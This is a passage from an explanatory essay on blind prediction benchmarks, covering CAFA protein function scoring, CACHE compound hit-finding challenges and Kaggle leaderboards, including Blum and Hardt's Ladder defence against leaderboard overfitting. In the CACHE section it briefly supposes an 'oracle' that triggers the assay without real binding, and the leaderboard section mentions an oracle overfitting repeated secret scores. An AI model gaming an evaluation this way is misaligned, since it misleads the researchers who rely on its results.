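CASP can set deadlines because a laboratory is already determining each structure. The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), which tests predictions of what proteins do, uses proteins whose functions nobody has promised to determine. Entrants predict the functions of tens of thousands of proteins. After submissions close, the organisers wait for experimental findings about some of those proteins to appear in public databases. They have run CAFA roughly every three years since 2010.

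Biologists need such predictions because experiments have established the functions of only a few of the more than 250 million sequences in UniProt, the main public protein database, according to *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors*.

### Waiting for the databases

Entrants describe functions with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 50,000 terms. Its three branches cover what a protein does chemically, such as binding DNA, the larger process it contributes to, such as long-term memory, and where in the cell it works. The terms form a hierarchy, so a protein labelled "DNA binding" also automatically gets the broader label "nucleic acid binding". An annotation links a protein to a term and includes a code for the type of evidence. CAFA accepts only annotations backed by experiments as true results.

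Friedberg and Radivojac, two of CAFA's organisers, explain in *Community-Wide Evaluation of Computational Function Prediction* (2017) why CAFA, unlike CASP, did not ask laboratories for unpublished findings. Laboratories want to publish quickly, and each works to its own schedule. Most study only one or a few proteins, while a reliable comparison of methods needs many. CAFA instead relies on biocurators, specialists who read papers and enter the findings in databases.

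Entrants have several months to submit predictions, and the organisers then wait at least several more for new experimental annotations. In the first round, 866 of the 50,000 targets gained them, and in the second, 3,681 of 100,000 did. The organisers could not score the rest. Organisers, assessors and biocurators may not officially compete.

This delay conceals the answers less reliably than CASP's confidentiality does, because a new database entry may describe an old discovery. In the third round, CAFA3, the organisers noticed many new annotations for the fungus *Candida albicans*. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) report in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* that these had been in a specialised *Candida* database long before the deadline and had only recently moved to the one CAFA used. The organisers deleted them from the test.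 A published finding that no curator has yet added to a database is harder to spot, but a program that searches the literature might use it. De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, therefore also scored entrants on a strict set of annotations that were unpublished at the time.

### Precision, recall and Fmax

Entrants give each predicted term a confidence between 0 and 1. The assessors choose a threshold t, keep the terms above it and calculate two fractions:

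precision = correct predicted terms / all predicted terms

recall = correct predicted terms / all true terms

Suppose experiments have established four terms for a protein, and an entrant has predicted eight terms with varying confidence.

| Threshold | Terms kept | Correct | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
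| 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

F is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. CAFA's main score is the highest F at any threshold:

Fmax = max over t of 2 × precision(t) × recall(t) / (precision(t) + recall(t))

Here Fmax is 0.75. In a real round, the assessors average precision and recall over all the scored proteins. They also choose the best threshold after the true results are in, so Fmax somewhat overstates how well the program would work for a biologist, who has to pick a threshold without those results.

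Entrants can also earn credit by predicting broad terms that apply to many proteins. The organisers measure this with a "naïve" baseline, which gives every protein the same predictions, based only on how common each term is in the database. A second baseline copies annotations from the target's known relatives, which it finds with BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences. In CAFA3, BLAST beat the naïve baseline on chemical functions but not on biological processes or locations in the cell, so an Fmax for either of those last two branches means little without the naïve score beside it. CAFA also reports Smin, which gives more weight to specific, informative terms. The best method for chemical functions in CAFA3 had a smaller lead on Smin than on Fmax.

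### When a missing annotation counts as an error

If a program predicts that a protein repairs DNA and the database has no such annotation, CAFA counts the prediction as wrong. But the database is incomplete, and the protein may repair DNA even though nobody has checked. Dessimoz, Škunca and Thomas raised this objection, known as the open-world problem, in *CAFA and the open world of protein function predictions* (2013). Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues point out in *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* (2014) that databases rarely record that a protein lacks a function. The assessors therefore usually cannot tell an absent function from an untested one.

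In Mousefunc, an earlier test of predictions for mouse genes, assessors hand-checked 36 confident predictions that had counted as errors. About 60% had support in the literature, according to *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment*, an independent analysis of the first CAFA. The share would probably have been lower for less confident predictions.

Friedberg and Radivojac reply that the problem has not substantially affected CAFA's results, partly because functions discovered later may be harder to predict. Jiang, Clark and colleagues explored this with simulations in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction* (2014). For example, an entrant might predict ten terms for a protein with ten known terms and get four right. Later experiments might then establish ten more terms, including some of the six that had been counted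 as errors.

| State of knowledge | True terms | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first assessment | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Later, if the entrant had predicted 4 of the 10 new terms | 20 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Later, if the entrant had predicted 2 of the 10 new terms | 20 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If the entrant predicts new terms as well as old ones, the first assessment understated F. If the entrant does half as well on new terms, which Jiang and colleagues consider arguably more realistic, F does not change in this example, and in their simulations it changed much less. The organisers' reply is therefore fairly convincing for F. But precision rises in both cases, and someone deciding whether to test a prediction in the laboratory cares mainly about precision. A 2020 paper from Dessimoz's laboratory, *Benchmarking gene ontology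 function predictions using negative annotations*, argues that CAFA systematically underestimates precision.

That paper proposes a test that gives equal attention to the functions proteins have and those they lack. The negative answers come from experts who trace functions through the family trees of related proteins. This test would penalise fewer correct predictions, but its answers would rest partly on expert inference instead of direct measurement.

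Waiting longer is another remedy. In the fourth round, CAFA4, annotations accumulated for five years, the longest wait so far. Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026) found in *On the state of protein function prediction* that the ranking of methods in the traditional tests stayed stable over those years. This is good evidence that a shorter wait is enough to compare methods. It doesn't show how often their predictions are right, because every entrant's measured precision could be too low without changing the ranking.

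### Which proteins acquire answers

The proteins that gain annotations during CAFA's waiting period are far from a random sample. Friedberg and Radivojac give two main reasons. Biomedical researchers concentrate on human health, so functions related to health are over-represented. Large studies that apply a single method to many proteins can also dominate the databases, although they usually produce only broad terms.

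"Protein binding", for example, means only that a protein attaches to another protein, and the attachment may have no biological purpose. In CAFA3, the organisers removed every protein whose only new annotation was this one. Without this step, entrants could have raised their scores by predicting "protein binding" for nearly every protein. Before the removal, terms at the third level of the hierarchy made up almost half of all annotations for chemical function; afterwards, the fifth level was the most common.

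Proteins that biologists have already studied also attract more study. The team that developed PROTEA, a function prediction program, compared two releases of the annotation database. They found 15,313 proteins that had gained annotations in a branch where they already had some, but only 2,831 that had previously had no experimental annotations. Until recently, CAFA's standard tests excluded new annotations in a branch where a protein already had some, so they missed most of what biologists were learning.

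Published predictions could also influence which proteins biologists choose to test. Suppose a popular program predicts that ten unstudied proteins are involved in memory, a little-known program predicts the same for ten others, and half of each program's predictions are correct. If biologists test only the popular program's ten, five of those proteins gain the annotation. The five failures usually leave no record, so those proteins are left out of CAFA's evaluation unless they gain some other annotation. The popular program then appears to have been right every time, and the little-known one appears to have missed all five discoveries. This bias comes entirely from the choice of which proteins to test, since none of the experiments gave a wrong result.

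The CAFA reports do not establish how often predictions direct experiments or whether this has changed any ranking. They do show that it can happen, because the organisers used earlier submissions to choose fly genes for a laboratory test. A wait of a few months leaves little time to plan, finish and publish an experiment suggested by the same round, but predictions that have been public for years have had more opportunity to influence research. Measuring the effect would require finding out why experimenters chose each protein, or comparing their choices with a random set.

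### Screens commissioned for the test

For CAFA3, the organisers arranged their own experiments. Three were genome-wide screens, in which researchers disable genes one at a time and look for a particular change. Such a screen tests nearly every gene available, so it gives negative results as well as positive ones, and its coverage doesn't depend on which genes are fashionable or on published predictions.

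The researchers screened *Candida albicans* and the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* for genes needed to form biofilms, the layers of cells that microbes build on surfaces. Normal *Candida* colonies wrinkle as they grow on agar, so a smooth or partly wrinkled mutant colony suggested that the missing gene mattered for biofilm formation. The researchers also checked whether the fungus left a ring of cells on plastic. They tested *Pseudomonas* mutants for motility as well, placing them in soft agar for about 17 hours to see which could not swim outwards.

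| Screen | Genes compared with the database | Linked to the function | Newly linked | Existing annotations confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Candida*, biofilm | 2,308 | 245 | 240 | 5 of 34 |
| *Pseudomonas*, biofilm | 4,056 | 541 | 532 | 9 of 34 |
| *Pseudomonas*, motility | 3,630 | 424 | 403 | 21 of 33 |

The number of new links shows how incomplete the databases were. Many existing annotations also went unconfirmed. The *Candida* screen confirmed only 15% of those for biofilms (last column), hardly more than the 11% of all genes that it linked to biofilms. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the disagreements to experimental conditions. The *Candida* gene for a protein called Wor1 matters for biofilms only in strains and conditions that produce a mating pheromone, which the screen did not include. One *Pseudomonas* gene, for the protein PhoB, affects swimming only when phosphate is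 scarce. Conversely, some mutants probably failed to swim because they could not make the vitamin biotin, which the growth medium lacked. A screen therefore tests whether a gene matters in a particular strain under particular conditions, but the Gene Ontology term that entrants predict does not specify a strain or conditions.

Entrants did poorly. The organisers scored them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen gene with the function above a randomly chosen gene without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. No method exceeded 0.60 for biofilms in either species, including those entered in CAFA-π, a separate competition the organisers ran for teams that wanted to concentrate on these screens.

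On both *Pseudomonas* screens, a simple baseline did better than every entrant. It looked for genes whose activity rose and fell with that of genes already known to have the function. Many entrants relied mainly on sequence comparisons, which work better for chemical functions than for processes that involve many proteins. This suggests that data on gene activity could improve their predictions. The low scores may also be partly due to how much the screens' results depended on laboratory conditions.

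The fourth experiment tested long-term memory in fruit flies. Female flies lay fewer eggs after they encounter wasps, which attack their young, and they keep doing so for some time after the wasps have gone. The researchers reduced the activity of 29 genes, one at a time, in a part of the fly brain associated with memory. They measured egg-laying during the first 24 hours after exposure and again from 24 to 48 hours. None of the genes was already annotated for long-term memory. The experiment linked 12 of them to it, although Zhou and colleagues also give the number as 11. Three genes affected how flies perceived the wasps.

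Some methods beat the baselines by a wide margin on this test, but it is much weaker evidence than the screens. The organisers had used earlier CAFA submissions to help choose the genes, so the test was not independent of the predictions. The sample was also tiny. With 12 positive genes and 17 others, a method that ranked them at random would have an AUC between about 0.28 and 0.72 in 95% of cases, and the best of several such methods could easily score higher. The experiment was more successful as a way to discover genes. It found 12 among 29 candidates, which is a good result for a laboratory that could not test the whole genome, but without a comparison group of randomly chosen genes it is hard to say how much the predictions contributed.

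### The latest rounds

The organisers published their reports on CAFA4 and CAFA5 only in 2026. CAFA4 drew 148 methods from 70 research groups and covered 46,205 proteins. Ramola and colleagues found clear improvement over the two previous rounds in all three branches of the Gene Ontology, though several older methods still reached the top ten in many of the tests. CAFA5 took submissions in 2023 through the data science platform Kaggle and improved on every earlier round. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues attribute this to language models trained on protein sequences, accurate predicted structures and the growing supply of experimental annotations. The added annotations gave the methods more examples to learn from, so better methods account for only part of the gain.

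Both reports added a test for proteins that already had some annotations in the branch being scored. Ramola and colleagues found that prediction methods performed worse on these proteins and that their rankings were less stable. One likely reason is that biologists often find a protein's more predictable functions first.

*The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation* (Friedberg, 2025) announced CAFA6 on Kaggle in October 2025, with $50,000 in prizes. CLIST's *Standings CAFA 6 Protein Function Prediction* gives 2 February 2026 as the closing date. As of early December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published a final assessment, so CAFA5 is the most recent round with a full report.

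Some of the organisers have also built LAFA, a service that keeps scoring methods between rounds. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that CAFA usually waits only four to six months before first scoring predictions, so a method can lose credit for correct predictions that experimenters confirm later. Developers submit a sealed copy of their program to LAFA that cannot download new data. The service scores the program's predictions each time a new version of the annotation database comes out, about every eight weeks, and can compare the results after four months with those after eight months.

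LAFA's first trial used 7,401 proteins that gained annotations between September 2025 and March 2026. PROTEA leads with an overall score of 0.391, just ahead of the program TransFew at 0.381. PROTEA scores 0.477 on proteins that previously had no experimental annotations but only 0.215 on those that already had some in the same branch. The trial was retrospective, because Phan and colleagues selected proteins whose new annotations had already appeared. A sealed program cannot look up those annotations, but its developers could still consult them before submitting it. Phan and colleagues suggest asking the database's curators to hold back some new annotations, so that LAFA could test a new method immediately against answers that its developers had not seen.

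## CACHE: testing answers that nobody knew in advance

Each CASP target has one true result, and a laboratory is already working on it. Many practical questions don't have a single answer that someone is already measuring. A chemist starting work on a drug wants to know which molecule binds to a certain protein, and there might be thousands of correct answers or none. Enamine, a company that makes compounds to order, had 36 billion molecules in its REAL catalogue at the time of the first challenge of this kind. Organisers could measure a few thousand of them in advance and keep the results secret, but an entrant searching the whole catalogue would almost certainly choose molecules they hadn't measured. CAFA's genome screens avoided this problem because a microbe has only a few thousand genes to test.

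In the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments (CACHE), entrants first predict which compounds will bind to a target, and an outside laboratory then tests those compounds. A compound that binds is called a "hit". The Structural Genomics Consortium, which also supplies targets to CASP, launched the challenges in December 2021, and the Canadian non-profit Conscience took them over in 2024. *CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments)* (Ackloo, Al-awar and colleagues, 2022) sets out the original plan, which CASP's co-founder Moult helped to write.

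### From nomination to second round

1. The organisers choose a protein and announce what is known about it. Some proteins have published structures and known binders, and others have neither.
2. Applicants describe their methods, and each scores five rival applications without seeing names. At most 25 teams get in, because experiments are expensive.
3. Each team has two or three months to nominate up to 100 compounds, normally from Enamine's catalogue.
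4. CACHE places one bulk order, and the laboratory tests every compound under the same protocol.
5. Teams with at least one promising compound nominate up to 50 purchasable relatives of it, called analogs, which the laboratory also tests.
6. A committee of scientists, mostly from drug companies, scores the results without knowing which team is which.

CACHE also sends every team the pooled list of first-round compounds, without the results, and asks them to predict which are active. This task is closer to CASP, since all the teams face the same question and the answers already exist. At the end, CACHE publishes the structures and measurements of all the compounds, including the failures, and entrants agree not to patent the compounds.

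### Telling a real hit from a false one

The main assay in Challenge 1 was surface plasmon resonance (SPR). The laboratory fixes the protein to a chip, runs a solution of the compound over it and measures how much sticks. Repeating this at several concentrations gives the dissociation constant, K_D, which is the concentration at which the compound occupies half of the protein. For simple binding at concentration c,

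share of the protein occupied = c / (c + K_D)

A lower K_D means tighter binding. At a concentration of 100 µM (micromoles per litre), a compound with a K_D of 10 µM occupies 91% of the protein, and one with a K_D of 150 µM occupies 40%.

Predicted compounds usually bind weakly if they bind at all, so the laboratory has to test them at high concentrations, where many precipitate or clump together. Clumps can produce a signal that looks like binding. In *CACHE Challenge #1*, Li, Ackloo and colleagues (2024) report that 53% of the first-round compounds they checked for this were not fully soluble at 200 µM. CACHE uses several controls:

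| What could produce a false hit | Control |
|---|---|
| The compound sticks to any protein | Test it on an unrelated protein |
| The compound clumps | Shine a laser through the solution and look for scattered light |
| The compound disturbs the instrument | Repeat the test with an assay based on a different physical effect |
| One sample or batch is misleading | Test analogs, some of which should also bind |
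| The assay does not work | Try compounds already known to bind, if there are any |

According to CACHE, the first round is lenient to avoid missing real hits, and the second is meant to remove false ones. One compound in Challenge 1 showed signs of clumping and bound weakly, with a K_D of 123 µM, so an ordinary drug project might have dropped it. Its analog dissolved properly, had a K_D of 56 µM and passed a second assay.

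Even in the lenient round, the laboratory probably missed some binders that its later threshold would have accepted. It tested a compound further only if the compound reached 50% of the expected maximum signal at 50 or 100 µM. By the formula above, a well-behaved compound with a K_D of 150 µM reaches only 40% at 100 µM.

### Challenge 1: the WDR domain of LRRK2

LRRK2 is the protein most often mutated in inherited Parkinson's disease. Its WDR domain is shaped like a doughnut, and CACHE asked for compounds that would bind in the central hole. Nobody had reported a compound that binds this domain, and the only structure showed it with nothing bound. The laboratory therefore had no known binder to check its assays with.

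| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Compounds tested in the first round | 1,955 from 23 teams |
| Signal strong enough for a closer look | 440 |
| K_D below 150 µM, sent to the second round | 73 (3.7%) from 18 teams |
| Analogs tested in the second round | 714, related to 42 of the 73 |
| Analogs with K_D below 150 µM | 31 (4.3%) |
| Chemical families confirmed by two kinds of assay | 7, from 7 teams |

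If most of the 73 compounds were real binders, their close analogs should have bound much more often than the original nominations did. The rate barely rose, and for 23 of the 42 compounds no analog passed. Many first-round hits may therefore have been false, although a small chemical change can also destroy weak binding, and the second round had stricter criteria.

The seven confirmed families bound weakly, with K_D values from 18 to 140 µM, and it is unclear whether they bind where the entrants intended. The laboratory obtained a crystal structure for only one compound, which sat between two copies of the protein instead of in the central hole. The compound bound equally well to a mutant protein that the laboratory made with a bulky amino acid filling that position, which suggests that it binds somewhere else in solution. The experiment supported the prediction that the molecule binds,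 but did not confirm the reasoning behind it.

Li and colleagues looked for features that the seven successful methods shared. Six included some machine learning, and five of those used deep learning. But 12 of the 23 entrants had used deep learning in their screening, so five or more of the seven would have used it about 22% of the time even if it made no difference. The pattern was stronger for simulations of how the protein moves, which four teams used to prepare several versions of the pocket. Three of the four succeeded. Chance would produce that about 7% of the time, and anyone who compares several features should expect to find a pattern like this eventually. Two of the seven relied entirely on conventional tools that chemists have used for decades, and did about as well as the rest.

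One of the successful programs, FRASE-bot, also did well in Challenge 2. *Targeting the RNA-Binding Site of SARS-CoV‑2 NSP13 by FRASE-bot* presents this as evidence that the earlier result was not luck. The evidence from this single repeat is mild, because a team would have had about a 26% chance of placing among the six best of 23 in Challenge 2 by luck alone. The program's success outside CACHE on another protein, CIB1, is further evidence.

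### Later challenges

Challenge 5 is the latest with final results. Challenge 6 was still in second-round testing in August 2026, and two more were at the prediction stage or awaiting compounds.

| Challenge and protein | Teams | Compounds | Hit rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: LRRK2 (Parkinson's disease) | 23 | 1,955 | 3.7% | 7 confirmed families |
| 2: Nsp13 (COVID-19 virus) | 23 | 1,957 | 0.7% | 6 best-performing methods |
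| 3: Nsp3 (COVID-19 virus) | 23 | 1,739 | 1.6% | 9 methods with a high-scoring compound |
| 4: CBLB (cancer) | 23 | 1,688 | 0.6% | 2 compounds clearly confirmed |
| 5: MCHR1 (metabolic disorders) | 24 | 1,455 | 3.0% | 9 successful methods |
| 6: SETDB1 (cancer) | 18 | 1,344 | 2.2% | 29 possible hits, 1 with high confidence |

The rate for Challenge 2 is the overall SPR hit rate in the Steinmann Group's *CACHE Challenge #2* (2025). For the others, it is the share of first-round compounds that CACHE advanced or, in Challenge 6, listed as possible hits. The rates do not show whether the field is improving, because the proteins, assays and thresholds differ between challenges. When the teams made their predictions for Challenge 5, chemists already knew more than 3,000 compounds that bound to the target, MCHR1, but nobody had published the protein's structure.

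Challenge 5 also had enough hits to make the pooled task informative. In Challenges 1 and 4, the organisers dropped that task from the evaluation because there were too few hits. The Barcelona company Pharmacelera had the highest score in Challenge 5 both for its best compound and on the pooled list, where it scored 89.9. One team that had found no hits of its own scored 48.4 on the pooled list, while another with a successful compound scored zero. Recognising a binder among 1,455 candidates and finding one among billions may be partly separate skills.

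Challenge 5 required compounds that block the receptor, not just bind to it. The laboratory tested 32 second-round compounds in cells, and 18 blocked it.

### What the entrant still controls

CACHE does not need CASP's precautions against early release, because a measurement that nobody has made cannot leak. Entrants also cannot choose the assay, move the threshold or judge the result, all of which researchers can do when they test their own predictions. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) notes that the definition of a hit varies from paper to paper, and describes one project whose cut-off was 300 µM in its first campaign, 200 µM in its second and 150 µM in its third.

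But the entrant decides which experiments the laboratory runs, and that choice can affect the measurements. Unlike a CASP prediction, which is a list of coordinates and cannot disturb a crystal, a CACHE answer is a physical substance that goes into the assay. CACHE reports that 45 analogs in Challenge 4 interfered with the fluorescence that the main assay measured, so the laboratory had to test them by SPR instead. No entrant appears to have chosen such compounds on purpose, but CACHE's *Challenge #5* announcement named the laboratory, the assay and the 30 µM threshold before anyone made a prediction. An oracle with that information might find it easier to name a compound that triggers the assay than one that binds. The main protections are the unrelated protein and the second assay, because a compound that doesn't bind would have to pass both checks.

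The choice of compound also affects whether the laboratory can confirm a hit. One of the second assays in Challenge 1 detects fluorine atoms, so it could not test compounds without fluorine. Li and colleagues therefore warn that a method outside the top seven did not necessarily fail. For Challenge 4, the laboratory put fluorine into the protein so that the assay could also test compounds without it.

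Entrants also choose the analogs. In Challenge 3, the most original hit had a K_D of 28 µM, but the team's second-round nominations were not closely related to it, so that round did not confirm the hit. *CACHE Challenge #3*, by Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues (2026), calls this unfortunate. If the organisers chose the analogs, the second round would be more independent of the entrant.

An entrant can also play it safe by nominating a compound similar to a known binder. The committee discourages this by scoring novelty separately. In Challenge 4, the compound with the most robust signal resembled compounds in earlier patents, and the team that nominated it scored zero for novelty.

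CACHE tests a team along with its software, since chemists often look through a program's suggestions before choosing which compounds to submit. In Challenge 3, seven of the nine top-performing teams said they had inspected the compounds by eye, compared with ten of all 23 teams. One successful entry used designs by players of Drugit, an online puzzle in which people build molecules inside a protein's pocket. Li and colleagues suggest that teams could submit sealed programs for the organisers to run, which would remove human judgement from the selection.

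### Compounds that nobody tested

The 1,955 compounds in Challenge 1 made up about one in 18 million of those in the catalogue. Nobody knows how many binders the catalogue contains, so CACHE can estimate a method's precision but not its recall. If every team overlooks the same kind of molecule, the results will not show it. Li and colleagues compare the teams with one another and do not describe a control set of random compounds, so it is hard to say how far a hit rate of 3.7% exceeds chance. Agreement between teams did not help identify binders, since compounds that closely resembled another team's choice had a hit rate of 3.6%, practically the same as the rest.

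Challenge 3 shows how hard it is to interpret a failure to find something. The organisers asked for new kinds of molecule, and more than 85% of the nominations were chemically novel. Yet 27 of the 28 compounds that advanced to the second round contained the same ring system as earlier binders, which imitates part of the protein's natural partner. Either the catalogue has few good alternatives or the programs cannot find them. Herasymenko and colleagues soaked all 1,739 compounds into crystals of the protein and found one that made the crucial contacts without the usual rings, but it bound too weakly to measure. This suggests that the catalogue contains alternatives, though perhaps not potent ones.

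Compounds that nobody sells are even harder to test. Three of the successful teams in Challenge 1 had programs that invented molecules, then searched the catalogue for the nearest purchasable ones. The laboratory tested those substitutes rather than the original designs, which could have been better or worse. Enamine also failed to make about 7% of the compounds that teams ordered. According to CACHE, entrants may obtain newly designed molecules themselves. That widens the range of answers, but CACHE's purity checks on active compounds matter more when the entrant supplies the sample.

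### Cost and time

Conscience's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that a team spends about $50,000 per round, including computing, the compounds and two months' salary for two people. At that rate, the 23 teams in the first round of Challenge 1 and the 18 in the second would have spent about $2.05 million, or roughly $290,000 per confirmed family. This excludes the laboratory tests, which CACHE pays for.

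Checking a compound that someone has already proposed costs far less. According to a reply in a forum thread that Christensen started about a related challenge, testing up to 50 compounds costs roughly 20,000 Canadian dollars, or C$400 each for a full batch. Members of the research community MAINFRAME do not have to pay this. Buying each compound typically adds US$20 to US$200.

The wait for results is a bigger drawback. CACHE (2023) released the first-round results of Challenge 1 in March 2023, about 15 months after the launch. Conscience says most challenges take 18 to 24 months, but its *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR* (2026) reports that Challenge 5 took 32, from December 2023 to August 2026. Developers may have replaced their programs by the time they learn how well the old versions did.

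## Competitions with public leaderboards: RNA folding and virtual cells

A CACHE entrant may wait more than a year for a score. Competitions on Kaggle, which hosted the two latest CAFA rounds, usually have a leaderboard, a public ranking that is updated while the competition is still running. Entrants can often see a score the same day, change their program and submit again. The quick feedback attracts thousands of people and helps them find their mistakes, but every score also reveals a little about the hidden answers. CASP avoids this by giving no scores until predictions have closed, and CAMEO by using new proteins every week.

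### Learning hidden answers from scores

Suppose a competition has five yes/no questions, and the leaderboard shows how many answers each submission got right. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits four sets of answers chosen by coin toss.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Guess A | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
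| Guess B | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Guess C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Guess D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Majority of A, B and C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The entrant sees only the last column. Guess D scored below half, so the entrant drops it and submits the majority vote of the other three, which gets four right. This works because a guess that scores above half agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. Its mistakes fall in random places, so the other guesses tend to outvote them.

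With 100 questions, random guesses average 50, and the ones that score above 50 average about 54. A majority vote turns that small advantage into a large one:

| Random submissions | Kept because they scored above 50 | Average public score of the majority vote | Average score on 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 56 | 50 |
| 54 | 25 | 67 | 50 |
| 220 | 101 | 81 | 50 |

After 220 submissions, the entrant has recovered much of the answer key and still knows nothing about the subject.

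Blum and Hardt (*The Ladder*, 2015) simulated this attack on a competition with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. As the attacker submitted more random guesses, the combined answer got more of the public labels right, but still only about half of the other 8,000.

Ordinary development has a weaker version of the same effect as submitting coin tosses. Someone who tries 50 changes to a program and keeps the ten that raise the public score will probably keep a few that helped on those questions only by chance. The same could happen with an oracle if its users scored each answer against a secret measurement, told it the score and let it try again.

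### Final test sets, submission limits and the Ladder

Kaggle's main defence is to split the hidden answers into two parts, one for the public leaderboard and one for the final ranking, which entrants see only when the competition is over. This protects the final ranking, but the public scores can still be too high, and entrants who trust them may choose the wrong program for the final test.

Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. At two submissions a day, the 220 guesses in the table would take 110 days. Rounding helps only if it is coarse enough to hide differences due to luck. With 4,000 labels, luck typically shifts a random guess's score by about 0.8 percentage points, but Kaggle at the time rounded to a thousandth of a percentage point.

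Blum and Hardt proposed an algorithm called the Ladder, which shows an entrant a new score only when it beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin:

1. The organisers choose a margin, say one percentage point.
2. The entrant makes a submission, and the algorithm compares its score with the best score shown so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and shows it.
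4. Otherwise the algorithm shows the old best score again.

An entrant whose best score is 70% and who then scores 70.6% sees 70% again. A score of 72.3% would appear as 72%. The attacker can no longer tell a guess that scored slightly above half from one that scored below it, so most submissions give the attacker almost no information. Each new record also makes the next one less likely. Among 1,000 random guesses, only about seven would set a record even if any improvement counted, and combining so few would help the attacker little.

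If k is the number of submissions and n the number of public labels, the attack can push an ordinary leaderboard's error up in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error stays, with high probability, below a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but, with 4,000 labels, raises the second by only about 11%. The guarantee covers any strategy an entrant might use, but it assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the organisers need about ten times as many labels if an entrant has ten accounts.

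The margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that sets it automatically with a statistical test. They tested it on real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, which had 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's because the entrants had not noticeably overfitted the public labels. Public feedback therefore does not always distort a competition much. Blum and Hardt suggest that entrants who use the leaderboard only to check for clear improvements already behave much as the Ladder would make them. The Ladder's drawback is that it hides small but real improvements from honest entrants.

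### Programs instead of answers

In February 2025, Rhiju Das, one of CASP16's RNA assessors, and colleagues launched a Kaggle competition to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA. CASP16 had shown little progress on RNA, and the best predictions still came from experts working partly by hand. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 1,700 teams took part.

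Entrants submitted programs, which Kaggle ran on its own servers, without internet access, on a hidden file of RNA sequences. Each program had to return five predicted structures for each sequence. To make the competition easier for newcomers, the organisers asked for the position of only one atom in each of the RNA's building blocks.

This arrangement tests a program more strictly than CASP's server category, where the program runs on the entrant's own machines. Once the program has received a target, nobody can adjust its answer by hand or look up what biologists have published about the target. The organisers can also store the program and run it months later, on structures that were not public when its developers submitted it. As with CAFA's follow-up service LAFA, this protects the test only if the developers don't know the answers when they submit.

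For the first seven weeks, the leaderboard used 20 RNA targets from CASP16 whose structures were still unpublished. Entrants could use the CASP16 predictions, scores and papers. In April the organisers removed the targets whose structures they expected to become public and added three from RNA-Puzzles, a separate blind challenge for RNA experts. The leaderboard then had eight targets. The organisers kept two more RNA-Puzzles targets on a private leaderboard that only they could see. Teams could submit two programs a day, or about 180 over the three months.

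The score was TM-align, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how closely the positions of the model's building blocks match the measured ones. A score above 0.45 indicates that the overall fold is right. The organisers took the best score among the five models for each target and averaged these scores over targets.

The baselines were AlphaFold3 and the human experts of the Vfold team, whom *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* ranks first overall. Several Kaggle teams had passed Vfold before the organisers changed the targets in April, but all of these teams then fell below it. The baselines' scores fell too, so the new targets were harder. Some teams may also have tuned their programs to the old targets. By the deadline at the end of May, 11 teams were ahead of Vfold, and the leading team, john, scored 0.671 to Vfold's 0.461.

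For the final test, each team chose two of its programs, and the organisers ran them on 20 targets that had not been used for the public leaderboard. Ten were RNA-Puzzles targets, and the other ten came from structures that independent laboratories released in the PDB after the deadline.

| | 10 RNA-Puzzles targets | 10 later PDB structures | All 20 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vfold (human experts) | 0.507 | did not attempt | did not attempt all |
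| Team john | 0.491 | 0.664 | 0.578 |
| Team odat | 0.418 | 0.706 | 0.562 |
| Team Eigen | 0.425 | 0.661 | 0.543 |
| AlphaFold3 | 0.396 | 0.533 | 0.464 |
| Closest structure already in the PDB | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.679 |

The same three teams came first on the public leaderboard and in the final test, so the public scores did identify the best programs. But those scores greatly exaggerated the programs' lead over the experts. On the public leaderboard, john was 0.21 ahead of Vfold, while on the ten final targets that both attempted, it was 0.016 behind. Lee and colleagues mention two advantages that the programs had on the public targets. Their developers had received feedback from the scores, and they worked on the CASP16 targets nearly a year after Vfold did, by which time related structures had come out. It is unclear how much each advantage contributed.

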